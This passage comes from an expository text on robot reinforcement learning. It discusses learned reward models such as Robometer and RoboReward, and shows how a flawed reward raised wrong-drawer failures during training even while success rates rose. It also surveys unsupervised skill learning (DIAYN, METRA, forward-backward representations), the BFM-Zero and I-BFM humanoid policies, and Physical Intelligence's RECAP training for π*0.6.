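*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by also training on comparisons. A successful demonstration can be ranked above a failed attempt at the same task without labelling the frames of the failed attempt. The model, Robometer, has 4 billion parameters. It estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame of a video and, when given two videos, the probability that the first is the better attempt.

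Hopper's comparisons came from people, but a program assembled Robometer's from over a million existing recordings of 21 kinds of robot. It paired demonstrations with real failures at the same task. It paired videos of different tasks under one instruction and scored the wrong task's video as zero progress. It also played parts of successful videos backward, so that the robot appeared to undo its work.

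The researchers measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the model's scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. The two RoboReward models reached 0.50 and 0.47.

On a real arm, DSRL with Robometer's rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With rewards from the smaller RoboReward model, the success rate reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. The reward models' outputs also determined when an attempt counted as a success, so people only had to reset the scene.

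RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a similar case in which a robot was told to put an onion in a pot but left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. According to the paper, existing reward models often rely on rough cues about the object or the action.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

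Robometer's training on mismatched instructions should have made it better at telling objects apart. Luo and colleagues tested this ability in the drawer experiments of *CriticHack*. The instruction was to open the middle drawer, but the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not open the middle one.

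All the training runs started from the same supervised policy as before. In some, the reward was again the simulator's true completion score. In others, it was Robometer's estimated probability of success, based on eight frames from a camera. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, but this did not affect Robometer's score.

Over five runs, training with Robometer raised the success rate by an average of 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Both rates rose in every run. Training on true completion had raised success by 13.9 points but wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results, and so did three runs with RoboReward 8B.

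| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

The columns on the right show results from a real arm. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on it without further training, using a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each percentage comes from 120 trials. The wrong-drawer failure rates for Robometer and true completion differed by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

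The effect was larger on another simulated task, in which the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a slightly different red cube alone. With the cubes in one arrangement, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, the same training reduced that share from 18% to zero.

### Why the usual checks passed

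Engineers usually check that a reward model can separate successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

A common measure for the first is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. When the only failures counted were those where the robot opened the wrong drawer, its AUROC was 0.539, little better than guessing.

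The overall figure looked good because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer. The other 352 mostly made little progress, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

If every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

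Luo and colleagues also rescored recorded attempts under different instructions. The scores fell almost to zero when they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", but when they changed it to opening the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. Subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one didn't help, because wrong-drawer failures then ranked above successes.

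The success rate rose because Robometer's reward still favoured pulling a drawer over waving the gripper about, and some of the additional pulls opened the right drawer. In other runs, which started from a different policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed before training without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

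### How training reweights attempts

The exponential rule from the strange-posture example also shows which outcomes become more common here. To derive it, suppose training maximises the average score minus the regularisation penalty, with the starting policy as the reference. If attempt i has probability qᵢ under the starting policy, probability pᵢ under the new one and score rᵢ, the quantity to maximise is

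Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a little probability to attempt i changes this quantity at a rate of

rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so any increase must come from another attempt. At the best policy, the rate is the same for every attempt. If it were not, moving probability from an attempt with a low rate to one with a high rate would be an improvement. Therefore log(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals rᵢ/β plus a constant, which gives

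pᵢ = qᵢ · exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This rough illustration uses β = 0.5 and gives every attempt the average score for its outcome. The averages below are Robometer's scores for the starting policy, with the figure for other failures calculated from the rest.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | Share after |
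|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 47% |

Successes score slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, yet both become more common at the expense of the other failures. What matters is whether an outcome scores above the average of all attempts, which is 0.32. This is exact for a very strong penalty, because exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, and the share of an outcome is multiplied by about

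1 + (its average score − the overall average)/β

The formula is an approximation, because the training algorithm did not use this exact penalty and could produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the individual scores and chose β to match the increase in reward that training had achieved. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. Over all eight runs, the real increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

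With a weak penalty, the highest scores matter most. In a separate experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sets of random numbers, and training concentrated on those with the highest scores. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. An engineer tracking the success rate would have noticed this fault but not the milder one.

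### A check before training and a repair

The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts, so engineers can apply it before training. They run the policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score above the average score of the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common.

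On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt. On the stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the scores of those two had to be compared. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from one of the positions, whichever cube it was. When the wrong cube was there, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and training made wrong stacks more common. When the cubes swapped places, correct stacks got the higher scores.

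The check was right in all nine of the paper's main studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person could label the videos by hand. But the person has to know which failures to look for. Labelling the videos in which the robot opened the wrong drawer would not reveal that a reward model also gives high scores for slamming the right one.

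Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward in simulation. After each attempt, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its original position, redraws the camera images and has Robometer score them. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show an unchanged cabinet. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

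Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%. In the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

Training with a simpler fix, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than a millimetre, reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, it had nudged another drawer at least that far.

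The redrawn images hide any damage to other objects. If the arm opened the middle drawer and knocked over a vase, the program would redraw the vase upright before Robometer scored the attempt. The method also can't be used for training on a real robot without some way to produce the redrawn images.

The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and one real cabinet. The partly open upper drawer may also have made the mistake unusually likely. The experiments show that a fault can worsen unnoticed while the success rate rises, but not how often this happens with other tasks and reward models.

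### What 27 reward models judge well

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks but did not train any policies. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The failures in the videos occurred naturally while learned policies controlled the robots. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, and whether the camera showed enough to tell. The researchers then tested 27 evaluators, including Robometer, RoboReward and several general-purpose models.

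The best reward models were good at comparing whole attempts. When attempts at a task differed in how much they completed, GPT-6.1 Sol, Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder each gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three quarters of the time. Choosing at random would have picked it less than half the time. Full successes were about twice as common as usual among the tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest. Scores like these can help an engineer choose which recordings to use for supervised training.

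The models were much worse at following an attempt from second to second. The benchmark records when the state of the task improves or gets worse, for example when a robot drops something it had already put away. Robometer detected 26% of the setbacks, and only 18% of those it reported were real. GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames at a time, detected 36%, and 33% of those it reported were real. The smaller RoboReward model detected 4%, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

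In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over after about 20 seconds. Five of the nine evaluators shown for this example lowered their scores, but two gave higher scores at the end than before the fall.

Putting an object down neatly in the wrong place is harder to detect as a setback than dropping it. The wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator compares it with the instruction, while a drop looks like a setback whatever the instruction was. Robometer was among the best evaluators at detecting wrong placements, but no specialised model detected more than half of them.

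Many reward models learn to predict progress from successful videos, where progress and elapsed time increase together. A model can therefore do well in training by estimating how much time has passed. A popular test has the same weakness: it measures whether the score rises steadily during successful videos, so a clock would get a perfect result. Robometer scored 0.94 out of 1 on this test in its own paper, and the RoboReward models 0.88, but the test doesn't measure whether either model would detect a falling shelf. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that when the state of the task and elapsed time diverged, most evaluators' scores tracked elapsed time.

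Hiding the important part of the scene made nearly all of the reward models less accurate, and none could report that the view was insufficient. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress. The simulated hand that seemed to hold a ball misled human judges because they, too, couldn't see enough of the scene. Additional cameras helped models that had a separate input for each view.

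Robometer did relatively well at rejecting failures in this benchmark. Few of the failed attempts with a missing effect or a broken instruction scored as high as a typical success at the same task. This doesn't contradict the drawer experiments, because a model can do well on average across 52 tasks and still confuse two similar drawers. Training is also a harder test than ranking a fixed set of videos. An overrated failure adds only one bad example to a set of filtered recordings, but a policy trained on the scores can learn to repeat the failure.

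### Unsafe behaviour that looks like progress

A robot can also move the right object to the right place and still behave badly. Tian and co-authors found that, on a real robot, learned reward models gave too much reward to behaviour that was unsafe or only superficially resembled the task, and that human evaluators rejected. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to test whether scores reflect what a robot has achieved.

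*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) gives the example of a robot that moves an object toward its destination but topples a blue bowl on the way. A progress score can keep rising throughout. To check whether a reward model catches such faults, the paper compares its ranking of several real attempts at the same task with a ranking based on people's judgements. The attempts come from RoboArena and cover seven task categories.

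Artificial failures don't prepare a reward model well for mistakes like the toppled bowl. Cutting a careful demonstration short produces an unfinished attempt, and changing the instruction produces an attempt at the wrong task. Neither makes the robot's movements less careful, and playing the video backward doesn't add a collision. Liang, Lin and colleagues note, citing Tian and co-authors, that natural failures include the subtle errors in safety and quality that artificial ones underrepresent. Even a few natural failures can help. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues cite evidence that including failed attempts as examples in a general vision-language model's prompt brings its rewards closer to people's.

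Another option is to add a separate check to the score. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) tested this on a real robot arm that pushed a block and moved cups. The researchers recorded 60 groups of five attempts and used a reward model to select one attempt from each group. In one group, a push that hit an obstacle scored well enough to be selected, but the check rejected it and chose a push that avoided the obstacle.

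With the audit, the number of selected attempts that completed the task rose only from 45 to 47 out of 60. The number that did so cleanly, without a collision, contact with the wrong object or an unnecessary recovery, rose from 35 to 42. The audit therefore reduced completed but unclean attempts from ten to five, although a sample of 60 is too small to estimate the benefit precisely.

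## A humanoid robot trained without a task reward

A general reward model can score many tasks, but the robot still has to learn each one by trial and error. In unsupervised reinforcement learning, the robot instead practises a range of behaviours before anyone has chosen a task.

### Rewarding skills that an observer can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN, after the initials of the title. At the start of each attempt, a program picks a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the robot's situation s and guesses the number. The discriminator learns by ordinary supervised learning, because the program knows which number it picked. The robot's reward at each step is

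log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, p is 1/4:

| Probability given to the correct skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.92 |
| 25% (no better than guessing) | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.28 |
| 100% | 1.39 (log 4) |

The robot therefore gets the most reward when each skill takes it to situations that the other skills do not reach. DIAYN also rewards random actions. This pushes the skills further apart, because skills with a lot of random movement are easy to confuse if they lead to similar situations.

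The term −log p(z) is the same for every skill, but it allows rewards to be above zero. Without it, the robot would do best to end each attempt as soon as possible, like a walking robot whose penalties outweigh its rewards.

In simulation, a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along curves, but never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then took the skill that scored best on a task reward and trained it further on that reward. This was faster than starting from scratch, not counting the time spent learning the skills. They also trained a policy to switch between the learned skills, which quickly learned to get the half-cheetah over hurdles.

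### Skills that are different but useless

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference between situations is enough to tell two skills apart. Suppose a robot's four skills are standing still with its left arm at 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees. A discriminator with accurate joint readings can always identify the skill in use, so each skill receives the maximum reward, log 4, at every step, and skills for running in four different directions would receive no more.

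Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, changed the reward to take distance into account. They define the distance between two situations as the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. A network φ places each situation on a map, and training limits how far a single step can move the robot on this map to a distance of 1. Each skill z is a direction on the map, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is

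(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the difference between the end and the start. If z has length 1, raising an arm to a position five steps away can yield a total reward of at most 5, while running to a place 200 steps away can yield up to 200.

METRA was the only method in the comparison that learned to move a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid around using only camera images. The researchers helped by colouring the floor so that the images showed where the robot was. They can also use the map to direct the robot to a goal, by choosing the skill that points from the robot's position on the map to the goal's.

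Curiosity rewards are another way to encourage practice. One kind rewards the robot for reaching situations that a predictive model gets wrong. As the model improves, the robot gets less reward for familiar situations and has to look for new ones. But pure noise never becomes predictable, so a robot could stand in front of a television showing static and keep collecting the reward forever. In principle, rewarding only the uncertainty that more data could remove avoids this problem.

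Curiosity can also fail when there is no noise. Park and colleagues found that pure exploration methods mostly produced chaotic movements and did not move the ant very far. A body with many joints can try practically endless combinations of angles.

### Turning a reward into a choice of policy

To use DIAYN's skills, an engineer still has to try them out or train another policy to choose between them. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) describes a method, called a forward-backward representation, that takes a reward function written after training and computes which policy to use.

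The method trains two networks. The backward network B describes each situation with a list of numbers. The forward network F summarises which situations the robot will reach if it takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy selected by a vector z. The two networks train together so that

F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

predicts how much time the robot will spend in any situation s′, relative to how common s′ is in the practice data. Later visits count for less. As in QT-Opt, each prediction trains on the prediction one step later, but no reward is involved.

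If we know how much time a policy will spend in each situation, we can calculate its return under any reward, by multiplying the time by the reward in that situation and adding up the results. With F and B, this calculation becomes very short. The engineer computes

z = the average of r(s) × B(s) over situations from practice

and gives z to the policy. The predicted return of each action is then F(s, a, z) · z, and the policy takes the action with the highest one.

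For example, suppose a robot has spent equal amounts of time walking forward and backward, each with its arms up and with its arms down. B describes these four situations with two numbers. The first is +1 for forward and −1 for backward, and the second is +1 for arms up and −1 for arms down. (The numbers that a real network learns rarely have such clear meanings.)

| Reward written after training | z |
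|---|---|
| 1 for walking forward | (0.5, 0) |
| 1 for having the arms up | (0, 0.5) |
| 1 for walking backward, plus 1 for having the arms up | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 for forward with arms up, or backward with arms down | (0, 0) |

In this example, F is the discounted sum of the B values of future situations. Take the third reward, and suppose F is (−8, 6) if the robot steps backward now and (−5, 6) if it first steps forward and has to reverse. The predicted returns are

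(−8)(−0.5) + (6)(0.5) = 7 and (−5)(−0.5) + (6)(0.5) = 5.5

so the robot steps backward. It needed no further training after receiving the reward.

In the last row of the table, the two rewarded situations cancel out, so z is the same as if there were no reward. Adding a third number to B, +1 for the two rewarded combinations and −1 for the others, would fix this weakness.

Touati and Ollivier prove that with perfect training and enough numbers, the method gives the best policy for every reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that this requires at least one number for every combination of situation and action. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so the method would need infinitely many numbers. With fewer, the errors in the predicted returns can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

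Zheng and colleagues also point out that F and the policies depend on each other, so it is unclear whether training converges. They propose a simpler version that makes predictions for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once. In ten simulated domains, it performed 24% better on average without further training.

### BFM-Zero on a real humanoid

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used forward-backward representations to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. It built on FB-CPR, an earlier algorithm that had controlled only a simulated humanoid.

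The researchers trained the policy in a simulator with 1,024 robots at once. Together, the robots took about 192 million time steps, or roughly 44 days of experience at 50 steps per second. The policy received many different values of z, each a list of 256 numbers. The researchers also varied friction and masses, added sensor noise and pushed the robots, as is done when training other walking robots.

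After training, there are three ways to tell the robot what to do:

- For a reward, a program computes z from 400,000 situations stored during practice.
- For a pose, z is simply the B value of that pose.
- For a motion, z combines the B values of the next few frames and changes as the motion continues.

Li and colleagues compared the version for the real robot with an idealised version that had complete information about the robot's state and used a simulator without random variations.

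| Test in simulation | Idealised version | Version for the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average total reward over 24 tasks (maximum 500) | 299 | 222 |
| Joint error when reaching a pose | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Joint error when tracking a motion | 1.07 | 1.10 |

The joint error combines the differences across all 29 joints, in radians, so an error of 1.10 corresponds to about 12 degrees per joint. Tracking was only slightly worse under the more realistic conditions, but the average reward fell by 26%. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse rewards, which penalise small mistakes heavily.

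The real G1 danced, walked in various styles and moved between poses. On six motions, its tracking error was equivalent to about 12 degrees per joint, compared with about 9 in the randomised simulator. It also followed simple rewards for speed, wrist height and pelvis height, and walked backward with its arms raised when the researchers added two rewards together. The researchers demonstrated these reward tests on the real robot but gave no success rates. When someone dragged the robot to the ground, it stood up and returned to a T-pose, although its only instruction was the z for that pose.

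If the first z does not work well, a program can search for a better one without changing the networks. The researchers attached a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original z, it lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They tried many values of z in simulation, repeatedly searching around the best ones. Levine and colleagues' grasping arm searched for movements in a similar way. With the new z, the real robot balanced for over 15 seconds. In another test, a similar search over a sequence of z values reduced the tracking error by about 29% for a leap on a floor with different friction.

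This search also needed a reward. To make the robot lift its right foot, the researchers added a term that equalled 1 whenever the foot was more than 15 cm up and the robot was not touching anything it shouldn't.

### Human motion and six penalties

BFM-Zero's training was unsupervised in the sense that it used no task rewards and no recordings of correct motor commands, but it used 40 recordings of human movement, totalling about 2.4 hours and converted to fit the G1. Much as in VICE, a discriminator learned to distinguish these recordings from the robot's own movements, and the policy received a reward for movements that looked human.

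The policy also trained on six penalties that the engineers wrote by hand:

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Joints near their limits | −10 |
| Rolling the ankles | −4 |
| Slipping feet | −2 |
| Contact between parts of the body | −1 |
| Badly oriented feet | −0.4 |
| Abrupt changes in commands | −0.1 |

Training without these penalties hardly changed the scores in simulation, and some even improved. But on the real robot, the resulting policy was highly unstable because it placed its feet less precisely and gave large motor commands that the simulator did not model accurately.

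Some evidence also suggests that human motion matters a great deal. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) lists scores for a simulated crawling task of 192 for FB-CPR, which uses human motion, and 26 for the plain forward-backward method. The FB-CPR score comes from the original FB-CPR paper, so the comparison is rough.

Relying on human motion also limits what the robot learns. According to *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), which introduced FB-CPR, the method struggles with movements unlike those in the recordings, including many on the ground. It also can't handle objects, because it senses only the robot's own body.

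### Carrying, pushing and kicking a box

*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to objects. It added a box's position and speed, and whether each hand was touching the box, to the robot's description of its situation. The training data included human movements with boxes as well as ordinary locomotion, and the policy again trained with auxiliary rewards and a reward for human-like movement.

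One policy learned to carry, push and kick a box. In simulation, an attempt counted as a success if the box ended within 20 cm of its target. Han and colleagues also disturbed the box or the robot halfway through the task, for example by knocking the robot to the ground.

| Task | No disturbance | Box disturbed | Robot disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 94% | 91% | 89% |
| Pushing | 75% | 46% | 74% |
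| Kicking | 70% | 57% | 60% |

OmniContact, a system that plans a motion and then follows it, carried the box almost as reliably without disturbances (93%). Its success rate fell to 60% when the box was disturbed and to 1% when the robot was knocked over. A planned motion is of little use after the robot has fallen, whereas I-BFM's policy can still choose actions that lead from there to the goal.

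An earlier version of the policy's training averaged the B values of the next eight steps, which could make it hard to distinguish situations that needed different first movements. Adding separate targets for the next step and the eighth raised the success rate for carrying from 51% to 94%.

A real G1 also carried, pushed and kicked a light box in a room with motion-capture cameras, and tried again after failed attempts. Han and colleagues don't give success rates for these tests.

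Carrying a box still took considerable reward design. The researchers divided each task into phases and wrote a reward for each phase. For carrying, the rewards covered grasping and lifting the box, moving it to the goal, lowering it and letting go. A program computed a z for each phase and switched from one z to another based on contact, progress and the distance to the box.

### Does this avoid reward design?

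Revising a reward takes much less computation when it is written after training. If a BFM-Zero robot raises its arms too high, an engineer can change the reward formula and compute a new z from stored situations, without retraining. The Reward Design Agent, which revises rewards by retraining, needed 40 training runs for each humanoid task.

The new reward can still be wrong, like the Eureka reward that led a humanoid to throw a package instead of pushing it. The preference for human-like movement would not rule this out, because people also throw things. It might keep the robot from exploiting some stranger loopholes, since the robot is unlikely to use a movement it has never practised.

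A correct reward can also produce the wrong z. Li and colleagues found that computing z from different random samples of stored situations could lead to different policies. With a simple reward for standing still, a few of the attempts went very badly. The source of the situations also mattered. Those from human recordings worked better for ordinary walking, while those from the robot's own practice worked better for less common tasks such as crouching and turning on the spot.

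Rare situations are a particular problem. Suppose a reward pays only for a position that occurs once in a million practised situations. A random sample of 400,000 situations has about a 67% chance of missing it, in which case z is zero and contains no information about the task. If the robot never came close to that position during practice, a larger sample won't help.

As with the delivery car, computing the reward for the bad behaviour shows whether the reward is at fault. If the reward is not at fault, the next step is to search for a better z in simulation. Li and colleagues did this with a model whose z had 1,024 numbers. The model did poorly on some walking tasks at first, but after the search it matched or outperformed models with a shorter z, so it had already learned the behaviour before the search. If a thorough search finds nothing, the robot probably needs more practice or different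 motion data.

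## A household and factory robot trained with demonstrations, corrections and rewards

In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a VLA that controls two robot arms and can make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Unlike BFM-Zero, which practised before anyone had chosen a task, π*0.6 practised the jobs it was going to do. It learned from demonstrations, from people who took over when it made mistakes, and from a reward.

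According to Physical Intelligence's 2025 post announcing *π*0.6*, a robot can fairly easily be trained by imitation to succeed half the time. Getting it to succeed every time is much harder, because small errors compound. Recordings of the robot's own attempts show where it goes wrong, but a policy that copied them all would learn to repeat its mistakes. The training therefore has to separate good actions from bad ones.

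### The RECAP procedure

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, describe the training method, which they call RECAP. It works as follows:

1. Train a value function and a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot.
2. Train the policy further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
3. Let the robot attempt the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
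4. Retrain the value function on all the data for that task.
5. Use the value function to mark each recorded action as good or bad, and retrain the policy on the marked actions.
6. Repeat from step 3 if necessary.

Each retraining starts from the general networks of step 1 instead of from those of the previous round, because this kept the policy from drifting over several rounds. One round takes an average of about 200 hours on a single H100 graphics processor.

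### A reward for finishing quickly

For every task, the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. Without that penalty, failing quickly would give a higher total reward than succeeding slowly, much as falling over could become the best policy for a walking robot.

In a successful attempt, the return from any moment onward is minus the number of steps remaining. The value function learns to predict this number by supervised learning, since a program can count the remaining steps in each recording. The network predicts a rescaled number between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others. QT-Opt instead trained each prediction partly on its prediction for the next step. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function trained that way might work better, but they found their method simple and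 highly reliable.

Suppose the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 200 to 150 while the robot takes 20 steps. It has collected 20 rewards of −1, and the value has risen from −200 to −150, so the advantage is

−20 + (−150) − (−200) = +30

The robot made 50 steps' worth of progress in 20 steps. If the prediction had fallen only to 190, the advantage would have been −10. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 260, the advantage would have been −80. The real system compares moments 50 steps apart, or one second of movement.

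A good value function helps to find mistakes that cause trouble only later. To make espresso, for example, the robot fills a portafilter, a metal filter with a handle, with coffee and locks it into the machine. If the robot picks up the portafilter at a bad angle, it may fail much later, when it tries to insert the portafilter. A good value function predicts a lower value as soon as the robot has the bad grip.

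### Training on good and bad actions

A program converts each advantage into the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and adds them to the policy's input, after the written instruction. The policy learns to reproduce the recorded action, as in behaviour cloning. A clumsy movement becomes a correct example of what to do when the input contains "Advantage: negative". When the robot is in use, the input always includes "Advantage: positive", so the robot no longer needs the value function.

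For example, suppose the robot has picked up the portafilter with a straight grip in 30% of its attempts and a tilted grip in 70%. The value function leads to a positive mark for 80% of the straight grips and 20% of the tilted ones. Plain imitation would use the straight grip 30% of the time. Among the actions with a positive mark, its share is

0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 63%

so the policy uses the straight grip about 63% of the time when the input is "positive". If the next round used only attempts by this improved policy, and the marks were as frequent as before, the share would rise to 87%.

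Training on the positive actions alone would also give 63%. Physical Intelligence says it keeps the other actions because large models generalise best from a lot of data. Even a failed attempt can help a network learn how cloth moves.

An action counts as "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold, not necessarily zero, that the engineers set for each task. The paper's earlier version, *π*0.6* (2025), lists their choices. About 30% of demonstrations counted as positive in the general training, and usually about 40% of the robot's attempts did later. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy trained on demonstrations was reliable but slow, the engineers raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data qualified.

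An operator's corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues concede that operators do not always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt an attempt. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it might not find on its own. The robot's own attempts provide evidence about its successes and failures.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

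The robot practised each task separately, which produced a specialised policy for each:

| Task | Time limit | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry | 500 seconds | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections |
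| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections |

The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, which the researchers tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On that task and on espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task.

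Throughput depends on both speed and reliability. If the failure rate halves from 20% to 10%, successes increase by only an eighth, so any larger gain in throughput has to come from speed. With T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Throughput rose by 50% overall. With boxes, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. Most of the remaining failures with boxes happened because the robot ran out of time.

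Physical Intelligence also ran the robot for long periods. The robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory. The paper reports 13 hours of continuous espresso making, while the company's post describes a run from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night.

The company tested its own system in the settings where the robot had practised. The success rates therefore show that practice made the robot better at using a particular espresso machine, but not how well it would use a different one.

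### Comparisons with other training methods

Amin and colleagues tried two other ways to train the policy on the same data for T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression, or AWR, copies recorded actions but gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage, so bad actions contribute almost nothing. If the weight is exp(advantage/10), an action with an advantage of +30 counts exp(4), or about 55, times as much as one with an advantage of −10. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were much slower than RECAP's.

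The other method was PPO, the usual choice for walking robots. PPO needs the probability of each action, which a flow-matching policy doesn't readily provide, so the researchers used an approximation. They also had to tightly restrict each update to keep training stable. Both PPO and AWR struggled to improve on the policy trained on demonstrations of the task.

The comparison covers only one task, and PPO had to learn from stored data. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that it would do worse in a simulator, where new attempts are easy to run.

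In another test, the researchers left the attempts the robot had made alone out of the training data. The policy trained on only demonstrations and corrections did worse than the one trained on everything. This is evidence that practice contributed something that human examples did not.

### Changing the label to correct a mistake

The researchers also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt that lay flat on the table, in a position from which the earlier policy often misfolded it. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

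The reward stayed the same, and people labelled an attempt as a failure if the collar faced down, so nobody had to write a formula for the collar's position.

Amin and colleagues present this as learning entirely from attempts made without human help. However, the appendix of the 2025 version lists 658 episodes with corrections among the data collected for the test. If the training included those episodes, imitation may account for some of the improvement.

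### What the success label leaves out

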